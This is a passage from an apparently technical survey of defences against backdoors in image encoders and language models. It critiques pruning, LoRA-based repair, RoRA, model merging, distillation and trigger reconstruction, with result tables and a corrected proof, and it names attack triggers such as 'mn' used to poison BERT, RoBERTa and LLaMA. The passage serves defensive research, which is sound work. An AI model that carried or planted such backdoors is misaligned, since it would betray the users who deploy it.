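$$\sigma_k^{(l)} > \mu^{(l)} + u\,s^{(l)},$$

with $u$ a setting that the defender chooses, $\mu^{(l)}$ the average of the layer's spectral norms and $s^{(l)}$ their standard deviation. If the values in a layer of 512 channels followed a normal distribution, $u=3$ would usually delete one channel or none, $u=1$ about 81, and $u=0$ half the layer.

Zhang and colleagues tried every value of $u$ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. They also used the backdoor's location, which no real defender knows, to decide where CLP pruned. It pruned only the encoder when the encoder was poisoned, only the head when the data were poisoned, and both in the same-trigger cases. No value of $u$ gave both high accuracy and a low attack success rate under any of the three threats. As $u$ fell, accuracy and attack success rate dropped almost together, so CLP was deleting useful channels about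 as readily as harmful ones.

Zhang and colleagues then used the known triggers to compare the substitute with the real quantity. In the last four convolutional layers of a ResNet18 trained from scratch on data with BadNets poison, channels with a larger $\sigma_k^{(l)}$ tended to change more when the trigger appeared. This link was no longer reliable in an encoder poisoned with DRUPE. They suggest that its backdoor is spread across more channels. A shift of length 1 in the features can come from one channel that changes by 1 or from a hundred channels that each change by 0.1, because $\sqrt{100\times 0.1^2}=1$. No single channel stands out in the second case, though the effect on the head can be just as large.

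However, the two networks in this comparison differ in both their training and their backdoors. One learned a simple patch from labelled data. The other is a pretrained encoder that an attacker fine-tuned with DRUPE, a method designed to keep triggered images close to clean ones. The broken link could come from encoder training in general or from DRUPE in particular, and testing an encoder with a cruder backdoor would help distinguish these explanations. The result for dataset poisoning is also hard to interpret, because CLP was originally applied only to convolutional layers and Zhang and colleagues had to extend it to the linear layers of the head.

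### Looking for clean elements instead

Given these failures, Zhang and colleagues call all nine methods reactive, because each starts with a description of poison (an outlier, an easy lesson, an over-sensitive channel) and looks for whatever matches it. Attackers can vary the trigger and where they insert it, and a change in training can make the description wrong even if the attack stays the same. Zhang and colleagues argue that clean samples and neurons are more stable and uniform, so a defender should find a few that are certainly clean and build on those, an approach they call proactive. Qi and colleagues had earlier used the word to mean intervening in training to expose the poison. CT is proactive under Qi's definition but reactive under Zhang's.

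The strongest argument for looking for clean samples instead of poison is that the search can safely reject many good images. A detector has to find nearly all the poison, since Pan and colleagues observed in full training on CIFAR-10 that about thirty missed images could still give an attack success rate above 30%. A method that only has to choose 50 trustworthy bird photographs from 6,250 images can reject every doubtful one, and at that stage it doesn't matter if it also rejects thousands of clean ones. This advantage shrinks later, because an accurate classifier needs far more than 50 bird photographs, and enlarging the trusted set means reconsidering the doubtful images.

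The experiments support the criticism of older defences better than they support the alternative. Zhang and colleagues compared full and head-only training directly for clustering and learning speed, and the expected difference weakened or vanished when only the head was trained, so those assumptions do depend on how the user trains. But each test covers only two attacks per threat, mostly on 32-by-32-pixel images with a small encoder. Zhang and colleagues also adapted all the older methods to head-only training themselves, while proposing a rival method. They used public code, and their agreement with Pan and colleagues on Activation Clustering and CT suggests that they adapted those two reasonably. The two groups' results for ASSET differ, however, which shows how much can depend on the adaptation.

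The claim that clean samples are easier to recognise is also an assumption, and none of the tests of the nine defences checks it. It could be wrong, because clean photographs of birds include odd angles, bad lighting and species that look like nothing else in the class. Confusion training offers some early evidence for the assumption. The images with the lowest loss were a mixture of clean and poisoned, but those with the highest loss were all clean. T-Core uses the high-loss end of the ranking to enlarge its trusted set.

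## Theory of why small weight updates leave a backdoor in place

A user who suspects that the encoder has a backdoor could try to remove it by training the encoder further on clean data, but training every weight takes too much compute. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less compute because it trains very few weights, yet it still alters layers throughout the model. However, it often leaves backdoors in place, and the research into why has mostly used language models.

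### LoRA and full fine-tuning on clean data

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each pretrained weight matrix $W_{\text{pre}}$ fixed and add the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W_{\text{pre}} + s\,\Delta W,\qquad \Delta W = BA,\qquad s=\frac{\alpha}{r}.$$

If $W_{\text{pre}}$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$. The rank $r$ is small, such as 8, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the user sets. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model. Full fine-tuning adjusts all $dk$ weights in the matrix, while LoRA trains $r(d+k)$ weights. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix with $r=8$, LoRA trains 16,384 weights, about 1.6% as many as the 1,048,576 in the full matrix.

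LoRA reduced the memory needed to train GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. LoRA saves less memory than head-only training because gradients still have to pass back through the frozen layers.

Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) tested how well backdoors survive this kind of training in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They poisoned three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA), then trained them on clean data as a user would. In the main test, the user's task was SST-2, classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker did not have SST-2 and planted the backdoor with IMDB reviews. One attack, a text version of BadNets, used the meaningless trigger "mn", and another, InSent, used the sentence "I watched this 3D movie".

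After LoRA training, InSent still succeeded on 100% of triggered sentences with LLaMA, compared with 14% after full fine-tuning. For BadNets with RoBERTa, the figures were 99.7% and 14%. But full fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors. BadNets still succeeded 78% of the time with BERT, and on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, both attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time with all three models. When the attacker had poisoned LLaMA with SST-2 itself, InSent's success rate after full fine-tuning was 99.7% instead of 14%.

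The clean data contain no trigger, so neither full fine-tuning nor LoRA trains against the backdoor directly. Full fine-tuning can still damage it through catastrophic forgetting, because training on the new task changes weights that the backdoor also uses. Zhao and colleagues attribute LoRA's failure to remove the backdoor to how few parameters it trains. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, instead blame the size and direction of the update.

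### When an update outweighs a backdoor

Luong and Chen analyse a single linear layer that turns an input into one score per class. Take an input $x$ whose correct class is $y$, and let $T(x)$ be the same input with the trigger and $t$ the target class. Both inputs are vectors of length 1. The margin on the triggered input is the score for the correct class minus the score for the target class:

$$M_s(T(x)) = c^\top (W_{\text{pre}} + s\,\Delta W)\,T(x).$$

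The vector $c$ has a 1 in position $y$, a −1 in position $t$ and zeros elsewhere. If the margin is negative, the target class scores higher than the correct one. If it is positive, the attack has failed, although with three or more classes another wrong class might still score highest.

Let $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ be the spectral norms (largest stretching factors) of $W_{\text{pre}}$ and $\Delta W$. The update can therefore shift the margin by at most $s\|c\|\sigma_\Delta$. Two further numbers describe how much of this potential the update uses, and in which direction:

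$$c^\top \Delta W x \;\ge\; \rho_{\text{cl}}\,\|c\|\,\sigma_\Delta,\qquad \big|c^\top \Delta W\,(T(x)-x)\big| \;\le\; \rho_{\text{tr}}\,\|c\|\,\sigma_\Delta.$$

The clean alignment $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ is the guaranteed push towards the correct class on the clean input, as a fraction of the maximum push. The trigger alignment $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ limits how much the trigger can change that push. The triggered input $T(x)$ is the clean input $x$ plus the change $T(x)-x$, so the push on $T(x)$ is at least $(\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}})\|c\|\sigma_\Delta$.

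Now suppose the poisoned weights pull the triggered input towards the target class with a strength of $\rho_{\text{bd}}\|c\|\sigma_{\text{pre}}$. Then

$$M_s(T(x)) \;\ge\; \|c\|\big(-\rho_{\text{bd}}\,\sigma_{\text{pre}} + s\,(\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}})\,\sigma_\Delta\big).$$

If $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ is larger than $\rho_{\text{tr}}$, the right-hand side is positive whenever $s$ exceeds

$$s^\star = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}.$$

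For example, let $\rho_{\text{cl}}=0.5$, $\rho_{\text{tr}}=0.1$ and $\rho_{\text{bd}}=0.2$, and let the pretrained weights have ten times the spectral norm of the update. The threshold is then $(0.2/0.4)\times 10 = 5$. The update can outweigh the backdoor without identifying the trigger, by favouring the correct class strongly enough. Luong and Chen call this task dominance.

### A gap in the proof

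The proof of this threshold contains an error. It needs the backdoor's pull to be at most $\rho_{\text{bd}}\|c\|\sigma_{\text{pre}}$, but the assumption that Luong and Chen cite for this step says the pull is at least that strong:

$$c^\top W_{\text{pre}}T(x) \;\le\; -\rho_{\text{bd}}\,\|c\|\,\sigma_{\text{pre}}.$$

A backdoor with true strength 0.8 satisfies this assumption with $\rho_{\text{bd}}=0.2$, because 0.8 is at least 0.2. The formula still gives a threshold of 5. But if the update contributes only its guaranteed minimum, the margin does not become positive until $s$ exceeds 20, so the proposition is false as stated.

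The repair is short. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the definition of the spectral norm,

$$\big|c^\top W_{\text{pre}}T(x)\big| \le \|c\|\,\|W_{\text{pre}}T(x)\| \le \|c\|\,\sigma_{\text{pre}},$$

so no backdoor can pull harder than $\rho_{\text{bd}}=1$. The safe threshold is therefore

$$s_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta},$$

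which is 25 in the example. The original formula also becomes correct if $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ stands for an upper limit on the backdoor's strength, but a defender would need the trigger to measure one below 1.

The assumption as written does support a result in the other direction. The update can raise the margin by at most $s\|c\|\sigma_\Delta$, so the backdoor is certain to survive when

$$s < \rho_{\text{bd}}\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}.$$

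In the example, the backdoor survives below the limit of 2 and fails above 25. Between those values, the outcome depends on details that the two numbers don't capture. In the paper's experiments, LoRA's usual setting is $s=2$ for BERT and RoBERTa and $s=1$ for LLaMA.

### Are LoRA's updates really too weak?

Luong and Chen measured spectral norms in BERT and RoBERTa and found that the pretrained weights' norm was far larger than the update's in every layer they plotted. They also scaled up a finished LoRA update in a poisoned LLaMA by a factor $s$. The attack success rate of BadNets stayed near its maximum for small and moderate $s$ and then dropped sharply, as expected if there is a threshold. At $s=128$, though, clean accuracy fell too. The proposition does not guarantee clean accuracy, since it covers only triggered inputs.

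Older figures suggest a smaller gap in at least one case. Hu and colleagues compared one weight matrix in the middle of GPT-3 with its rank-4 update, using the Frobenius norm, which combines all of a matrix's singular values (its stretching factors in different directions). The pretrained matrix had a norm of 61.95, or 21.67 counting only its four strongest directions, and the update had a norm of 6.91. These figures imply that the ratio $\sigma_{\text{pre}}/\sigma_\Delta$ is between about 1.6 and 6.3.

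The comparison to full fine-tuning has a more serious problem. Full fine-tuning also ends at $W_{\text{pre}}$ plus some update, so if weakness explains why LoRA forgets less, the update from full fine-tuning should be stronger. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the opposite in models without backdoors. LoRA added new directions with singular values among a matrix's ten largest, while full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to existing directions. LoRA still usually forgot less of the model's general language ability, although it forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates. Luong and Chen report no spectral norms for fully fine-tuned models, so they can't show that strength accounts for the difference.

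Their evidence on direction is also mixed. They argue that the poisoned model can already do most of the user's task, so LoRA has little to learn and $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ stays small. BERT poisoned with BadNets reaches 76% on SST-2 before any fine-tuning, but LLaMA reaches only 51%, about the same as guessing. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, then raised LLaMA's accuracy to 94.7% and still left an attack success rate of 99.7%. This update had therefore learned a good deal about the task without removing the backdoor, unless LLaMA's low starting score came only from a badly placed boundary between the classes.

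*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), a study of retraining edited LoRA adapters, gives better evidence that direction matters. Adapters with the same Frobenius norm had attack success rates of 0% and 100% after one epoch.

### RoRA

Luong and Chen propose a modified LoRA, called RoRA (regularized low-rank adaptation), with three changes intended to bring the update past the threshold.

The first is dropout on the pretrained weights. During training, the layer computes with

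$$W = \mathrm{Dropout}_p(W_{\text{pre}}) + s\,\Delta W,$$

which randomly removes a share $p$ of the pretrained contribution, usually 10%. The update has to make up for what is missing, so it should learn more of the task and $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ should rise.

The second change is a penalty meant to keep the update away from directions that the pretrained weights already use, since the backdoor may be among them. With the singular value decomposition $W_{\text{pre}}=U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the output and input directions, training adds $\lambda$ times

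$$\Omega(A,B) = \|U^\top B\|_F^2 + \|AV\|_F^2$$

to the loss. However, a square matrix of full rank uses every direction. $U$ and $V$ then only rotate $B$ and $A$, which leaves their norms unchanged, so the penalty equals $\|B\|_F^2+\|A\|_F^2$. That is ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the update without steering it. The penalty can steer it only if $U$ and $V$ contain just some of the directions, such as the strongest ones, and the formula does not specify this.

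After training, RoRA rescales the update in the top three layers, using a separate factor for each layer:

$$s = \frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}.$$

In the worked example this gives $s=10$, which is above the published threshold of 5 but below the safe threshold of 25. Luong and Chen justify the rule by claiming that the first two changes bring $\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}$ close to 1. That would require almost every clean input to point in the direction that the update stretches most, which is unlikely for a varied set of sentences.

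The experiments used BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA, each poisoned with 1,500 examples that contained a trigger but kept their correct labels. Before fine-tuning, every attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The experiments compared full fine-tuning, LoRA, three LoRA variants and three defences that alter each input when the model is used. ONION deletes words that make a sentence unusually improbable, back-translation translates the sentence into German and back, and SCPD rewrites it in a fixed grammatical pattern.

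Luong and Chen left out PSIM, a defence proposed by Zhao and colleagues, because it never answers the inputs it rejects. PSIM trains a second copy of the poisoned model on random labels, much as confusion training does, and rejects any input that this copy still classifies with high confidence. The table includes PSIM, with the user's classifier trained by LoRA. Each cell shows clean accuracy and attack success rate on SST-2, in per cent.

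| Model and attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with ONION | LoRA with PSIM | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BadNets | 93.1 / 77.6 | 92.0 / 99.7 | 90.5 / 20.7 | 90.0 / 7.9 | 92.5 / 7.5 |
| BERT, InSent | 92.5 / 68.2 | 92.5 / 100 | 90.9 / 93.5 | 86.3 / 17.8 | 91.7 / 10.5 |
| RoBERTa, BadNets | 95.4 / 13.8 | 95.7 / 99.7 | 94.0 / 18.8 | 95.7 / 0 | 96.0 / 6.5 |
| RoBERTa, InSent | 95.6 / 9.4 | 95.7 / 87.1 | 93.9 / 78.4 | 95.6 / 0.1 | 95.8 / 17.1 |
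| LLaMA, BadNets | 92.2 / 33.7 | 95.9 / 100 | 90.7 / 21.5 | 94.8 / 0 | 93.7 / 2.3 |
| LLaMA, InSent | 94.0 / 14.2 | 96.1 / 100 | 91.2 / 93.8 | 94.5 / 0 | 94.3 / 11.9 |

A clean two-class classifier with 92.5% accuracy would have an attack success rate of about 7.5% if its error rate were the same for both classes, so RoRA seems to have removed BadNets from BERT almost completely. PSIM does better on RoBERTa and LLaMA, but it leaves the backdoor in the model and needs a second model at inference.

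On CR, a set of customer reviews, attacks succeeded 84% to 100% of the time under LoRA and 1% to 10% under RoRA. RoRA did worse on CoLA, where the success rate of BadNets fell to about 5% for BERT and RoBERTa but only to 30% for LLaMA. InSent still worked 60% of the time on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa. RoRA's training steps took 6% to 17% longer than LoRA's.

The comparison somewhat favours RoRA because Luong and Chen report their method's best result from several runs, while the figures for full fine-tuning, LoRA and the three input defences come from Zhao and colleagues. Luong and Chen's input-defence figures for LLaMA on SST-2 match the experiment in which the attacker had the user's own dataset, so the table uses the matching figures from Zhao and colleagues instead.

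RoRA also depends on a well-chosen dropout rate. For LLaMA with BadNets, the attack success rate was 2% at $p=0.1$ but 54% at $p=0.05$. A user without triggered examples would not notice the difference.

Dropout seems to contribute the most to removing the backdoor. Alone, it lowered InSent's success rate on LLaMA from 100% to 13%, close to the full method's 12%, while the penalty alone left it at 98%. On RoBERTa, however, dropout alone left InSent at 66%, and only the full method brought it down to 17%. Dropout and the penalty were not tested together without rescaling, so it is unclear how much rescaling adds. RoRA also worked less well when combined with other LoRA variants. With PiSSA, which starts the update from the pretrained matrix's strongest directions, InSent still succeeded 94% of the time on CR with LLaMA.

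### How far a result for one layer reaches

Luong and Chen describe their analysis as mainly linearized, and RoRA's success does not confirm the threshold for a deep network. Even two linear layers in a row behave differently from one:

$$(W_2+s\Delta W_2)(W_1+s\Delta W_1) = W_2W_1 + s(\Delta W_2W_1+W_2\Delta W_1)+s^2\Delta W_2\Delta W_1.$$

With more than one layer, the effect of $s$ is no longer proportional, and an update in the first layer changes the input to the second. Real networks also have activation functions between layers, and many rescale the signal after each layer, which can cancel part of an increase in the signal's size. The safe threshold is therefore guaranteed only for a single linear layer and is a rough guide for anything larger.

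If an image encoder poisoned by BadEncoder gave a triggered truck exactly the same features as a real bird, any classification head would give both images the same label, so rescaling the last layer could not help. The encoder itself would have to change, which is possible with LoRA but not with head-only training.

### The case for blaming low rank

Some evidence also supports the older explanation. Zhao and colleagues compared two methods that train small added prompts instead of weight updates. The one with more trainable parameters left an average attack success rate of 59% on RoBERTa, compared with 90% for the other. Outside backdoor research, *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Narula, Sharma and colleagues) proposes that the pattern of forgetting in a medical language model depends on the adapter's rank.

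The single-layer analysis can't show whether an update's low rank helps leave a backdoor in place. With two classes, the margin depends on only one combination of the rows of the weight matrix, and a rank-1 update can change that combination in any way that full fine-tuning can. Any effect of rank must come from the deeper layers, which the proposition does not cover.

Some experiments suggest that low rank makes forgetting less likely but does not prevent it. *ProjLens* (2026), which examines backdoors in models that handle both images and text, found that subtracting one rank-1 component of the difference between poisoned and clean weights often weakened the backdoor considerably. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, accept the explanation that backdoors survive because few parameters are updated, yet raising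 LoRA's rank did not remove the backdoor in their tests. That result is hard to interpret because a higher $r$ also lowers the scaling factor $s=\alpha/r$ unless $\alpha$ rises with it.

W2SDefense also uses LoRA, but trains the poisoned model to match a clean one. It first trains a small clean model on the user's task, then uses LoRA to make the poisoned model's features and predictions match the small model's. For the BadNets attack on SST-2, this lowered the attack success rate in LLaMA3 from 99.8% to 2.2%. In a separate test with the InSent attack, LoRA trained on the labels alone left the rate at 99.9%, while matching the features as well lowered it to 5.4%. A low-rank update can therefore remove a backdoor when it is trained to match a clean model, but the user first has to obtain that model.

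## Repair with a few clean samples or a clean reference model

W2SDefense needs a clean model, and most other repairs need at least some clean images. The T-Core paper assumes the user has neither. This is a strict assumption, since someone who wants to tell birds from trucks can usually photograph a few of each. Many of these repairs also require computing gradients through the whole network, which is often harder for a user on a small budget than collecting a few clean images.

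### Pruning and fine-tuning

Fine-Pruning (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) is an early example of repair with clean samples. It runs clean images through the classifier, deletes the channels that respond least to them, and fine-tunes the rest on clean data. The deletion removes a backdoor only if the backdoor uses channels that clean images leave idle, so an attacker can avoid it by putting the backdoor in channels that the classifier also needs for clean images.

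Later methods changed what the fine-tuning optimises. Write $w$ for all the weights in the classifier, encoder and head together, and $L(w)$ for the loss on clean images. FT-SAM (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) solves

$$\min_w \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon).$$

At each step, sharpness-aware minimization moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This requires two gradient computations per step instead of one. The neurons involved in a backdoor often have unusually large weights, and the method tends to shrink those weights.

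I-BAU (Zeng and colleagues, 2022) looks for a substitute for the unknown trigger:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\delta\|\le C} \sum_i \ell\big(h_w(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner problem finds the one pattern $\delta$ that causes the most errors when added to every clean image. Because the same pattern has to work on every image, it behaves somewhat like a trigger. The outer problem trains the classifier to label the images correctly despite the pattern.

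TSBD, a two-stage defence that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, first makes the classifier unlearn clean images and ranks neurons by how much their weights change. Neurons that change a lot also tend to change a lot when a model unlearns triggered images, so the ranking identifies likely backdoor neurons without using the trigger. TSBD resets some of the weights in those neurons, then fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large gradients, because ordinary fine-tuning can reactivate the backdoor.

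*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang et al., 2025) compares Fine-Pruning, FT-SAM and I-BAU with the paper's own method, TSC, which merges models. The attacks poisoned 1% of the training set, and each defence had clean images equal to 5% of the training set. SAPA, a recent attack, optimises the poisoned images so that small changes in the weights have little effect on the backdoor. The table shows clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent.

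| Dataset and attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | FT-SAM | I-BAU | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 93.1 / 74.7 | 92.6 / 2.3 | 92.4 / 1.6 | 87.8 / 2.3 | 90.7 / 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 93.8 / 94.9 | 92.9 / 69.7 | 93.0 / 49.4 | 89.6 / 25.7 | 91.1 / 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, SAPA | 94.0 / 100 | 92.3 / 92.2 | 93.1 / 79.8 | 86.7 / 15.2 | 90.4 / 7.4 |
| ImageNet100, BadNets | 84.6 / 99.9 | 83.1 / 9.6 | 83.9 / 24.1 | 71.5 / 43.7 | 78.1 / 0.1 |
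| ImageNet100, Blended | 84.9 / 98.0 | 83.4 / 69.2 | 83.9 / 82.0 | 73.1 / 61.3 | 75.9 / 6.4 |

All four methods removed the simple BadNets patch backdoor from the CIFAR-10 classifier, so success against BadNets on small images is weak evidence that a repair method works well. Fine-Pruning and FT-SAM kept almost all the accuracy but left the Blended backdoor largely intact. TSC removed the Blended backdoor but reduced accuracy on ImageNet100 by nine points.

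Results for the older methods also vary a lot between papers. After Fine-Pruning, the Blended attack still succeeded 70% of the time here, and 49% of the time when 5% of the training set was poisoned. In another test on CIFAR-10, with 10% poisoned, it succeeded only 9% of the time. More poison may make a backdoor easier to remove, but the networks and the amount of clean data also differed.

That last figure comes from *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues), which proposes a method, LMR, that needs very few clean images. LMR first identifies the target class by training the classifier to give wrong answers on a small clean batch until its accuracy is close to chance. The backdoor survives this training, so the damaged classifier favours the target class. LMR then picks the class with the highest average log-probability, which was the right one in every test.

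LMR then returns to the original classifier and pushes that class away from everything else. Let $z_j$ be the classifier's raw score for class $j$, let $t$ be the suspected target class, and let $(a)_+$ mean $a$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. For every clean image from another class, the main penalty is

$$\Big(z_t-\max_{j\ne t}z_j+m_1\Big)_+,\qquad m_1=3.$$

The penalty disappears once the highest logit among the other classes exceeds that of the suspected class $t$ by at least 3. At a lead of 3, that other class is about 20 times as probable as $t$ ($e^3\approx20$). A smaller penalty keeps the correct class ahead of its closest rival, and ordinary training continues on all classes except $t$. If $t$ is "bird", the classifier can barely recognise real birds by the end of this phase.

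To help the classifier recognize birds again without restoring the backdoor, LMR finds the input features of the last layer whose weights for class $t$ changed most. It permanently disconnects those features from the last layer and fine-tunes the classifier on all the clean images.

Using a small set of clean images, LMR lowered the average success rate of nine attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.8% to 0.5%, and accuracy fell by half a point. On ImageNet, with seven attacks, the success rate fell from 94.2% to 0.7%. The size of the clean set is unclear because Yang and colleagues describe it both as about 1% of the training set and as 1% of the test set, which for CIFAR-10 would be 500 and 100 images respectively.

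According to the paper, 0.1% of the training data is enough, which would be 50 images for CIFAR-10. With only ten images, LMR still lowered the attack success rate to about 0.5% for BadNets and for LIRA, which uses an invisible trigger. A person can easily take or check ten photographs. If this result holds for other attacks, a shortage of clean data is a much weaker reason to avoid this kind of repair than a shortage of memory.

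The computation is also small, since the example run Yang and colleagues plot takes only 20 passes over the clean set. But LMR updates the whole network. A head-only version would probably fail against BadEncoder, because that backdoor lies in the encoder's features. Yang and colleagues did not test attacks on self-supervised encoders. Their procedure also always outputs a target class, even if the classifier has no backdoor.

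### Adding a layer or merging models

The Neural Polarizer, also from Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), inserts one small linear layer into the network and leaves the original weights unchanged. It trains this layer on clean images and on altered copies designed to fool the classifier, which stand in for triggered images. The layer should learn to pass on information about the object and block information about the trigger.

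This method trains very few weights, but like LoRA, it saves less memory than head-only training, because making the altered copies requires computing gradients back to the input. Against BadEncoder, the new layer would have to be inside the encoder.

TSC (Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity) relies on the fact that the order of neurons within a layer doesn't matter. Consider a tiny network with two hidden neurons:

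$$f(x)=u\,\sigma(a\cdot x)+v\,\sigma(b\cdot x).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, $a$ and $b$ are the neurons' input weights, and $u$ and $v$ are their output weights. Swapping the two neurons gives a second network with differently arranged weights but exactly the same output. If we now average the weights of the two networks, both hidden neurons have input weights $(a+b)/2$, and the result is

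$$f_{\text{mid}}(x)=(u+v)\,\sigma\big(\tfrac12(a+b)\cdot x\big).$$

If one neuron responded to a trigger and the other to beaks, the averaged network has no neuron for either. Training on clean images can restore the response to beaks, but it doesn't push the network to respond to the trigger again, because those images don't contain it.

TSC does this on a large scale. It makes a copy of the backdoored model and reorders the neurons in each layer so that their outputs differ as much as possible from the original order. It then connects the original weights $\theta_A$ and the reordered weights $\theta_B$ by a curve:

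$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_A+2t(1-t)\,\theta_{AB}+t^2\theta_B.$$

Training adjusts only the middle point $\theta_{AB}$, lowering the loss on clean images at randomly chosen positions along the curve. TSC takes the model at $t=0.4$, which mixes the three sets of weights in shares of 36%, 48% and 16%. This model has lost much of the backdoor but also some accuracy. To recover it, TSC reorders the model's neurons to match the original again, trains a second curve between the two models, and takes another point from that curve. It repeats the whole procedure three times for an ordinary classifier and twice for a self-supervised encoder.

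The theory behind TSC is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Peng and colleagues prove that reordering the neurons raises an upper bound on the loss along the curve. A higher bound allows the loss on triggered images to rise but doesn't force it to, so the evidence that TSC removes backdoors is experimental. The bound also rises for clean images, which is why TSC needs its second stage.

TSC can use whatever loss the provider used for pretraining, so it can repair an encoder without labels. Peng and colleagues tested this against BadEncoder, an attack that succeeded at least 97.9% of the time before the repair. The comparison method, MCR, draws a similar curve between the backdoored model and a slightly fine-tuned copy but doesn't reorder any neurons. The last two columns show clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent. The CLIP rows are for a classifier trained on the encoder's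 features.

| Encoder's pretraining data | User's task | Accuracy before repair | MCR | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 76.7 | 74.9 / 7.9 | 71.1 / 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 81.1 | 75.5 / 0.5 | 77.6 / 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 63.1 | 57.4 / 65.6 | 64.1 / 10.3 |
| ImageNet | STL-10 | 94.9 | 90.2 / 2.1 | 87.0 / 3.1 |
| ImageNet | GTSRB | 75.9 | 72.4 / 0.1 | 69.5 / 6.5 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 72.6 | 71.3 / 34.2 | 66.4 / 3.6 |
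| CLIP's image–text pairs | STL-10 | 97.1 | 96.4 / 99.9 | 94.2 / 0.7 |
| CLIP's image–text pairs | Food101 | 72.6 | 72.4 / 96.6 | 69.3 / 1.0 |
| CLIP's image–text pairs | VOC2007 | 76.1 | 75.5 / 99.9 | 78.4 / 0.3 |

TSC clearly did better than the simpler MCR on CLIP and SVHN. In the other four tests, MCR also removed the backdoor, and in three of them it kept about three to four points more accuracy. The 10.3% that TSC left on SVHN may be a remnant of the backdoor, since ordinary errors at that accuracy would produce about 4%.

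In all tests except those on CLIP, TSC used 5% of the encoder's own pretraining images, which a user usually can't get. The CLIP tests are more realistic. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so Peng and colleagues instead used MS-COCO, a public set of about 120,000 captioned images.

With these settings, TSC also takes a lot of training. For an encoder, it trains two curves in each of two rounds, at 200 epochs per curve, for a total of 800 passes over the clean data. That equals 40 passes over the full pretraining set if the clean data is 5% of it, or about 96 million images processed if the clean data is MS-COCO. Training a curve also requires holding three sets of weights in memory. TSC needs much less compute than pretraining CLIP, but far more than is available to someone who can train only a head.

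### Distilling a new encoder

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. SSL-Distillation applies this to self-supervised encoders. In its simplest form, the student $g_S$ learns to reproduce the features of the suspect encoder $g_T$ on clean images by minimising

$$\sum_i \|g_S(x_i)-g_T(x_i)\|^2.$$

This needs no labels. The clean images contain no trigger, so they give the student little opportunity to learn the teacher's response to it.

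A student that starts as a copy of the teacher already has the backdoor, and its features match the teacher's from the first step. A student that starts with random weights has no backdoor, but it must learn everything useful from the available images. MIMIC (Han and colleagues, 2025) starts from random weights and uses clean data amounting to less than 5% of the training set. To get more out of each image, it measures the mutual information between the teacher's layers and the teacher's final features, which helps locate useful knowledge. The student then learns to match the teacher in those places, and also to match the teacher's attention, meaning the parts of the image to which a layer responds most.

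Both methods train an entire encoder. A smaller student would need less memory but might be less accurate. Another risk is that a trigger resembles something in ordinary images. If a green sticky note activates a traffic-sign backdoor, the student could learn part of the teacher's response to the trigger from clean photographs with green rectangles.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who knew the trigger could easily repair the classifier by adding the trigger to clean images, keeping the correct labels, and training the classifier to ignore it. MARTINI and CLIP-Inspector both try to reconstruct a pattern that works like the trigger.

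*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a company pays a provider to adapt CLIP to its task. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with the features of short texts such as "a photo of a dog". The provider uses CoCoOp, which keeps both of CLIP's encoders frozen and uses a small network to adjust the text for each image. A dishonest provider can plant a backdoor in this network, so checking the encoders would not reveal it.

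CLIP-Inspector takes 1,000 unlabelled images unrelated to the task, called $U$ here, and tries every class $c$ in turn. If $s_c(x)$ is the model's score for class $c$, it searches for a pattern $\delta$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}\Big[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\ne c}s_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big],\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le \tfrac{4}{255}.$$

The limit on $\delta$ keeps the pattern nearly invisible. A real target class should stand out because the search succeeds quickly and the pattern works on most images. CLIP-Inspector combines these two signs into a score for each class and flags the model as backdoored if one class's score is at least two standard deviations above the average.

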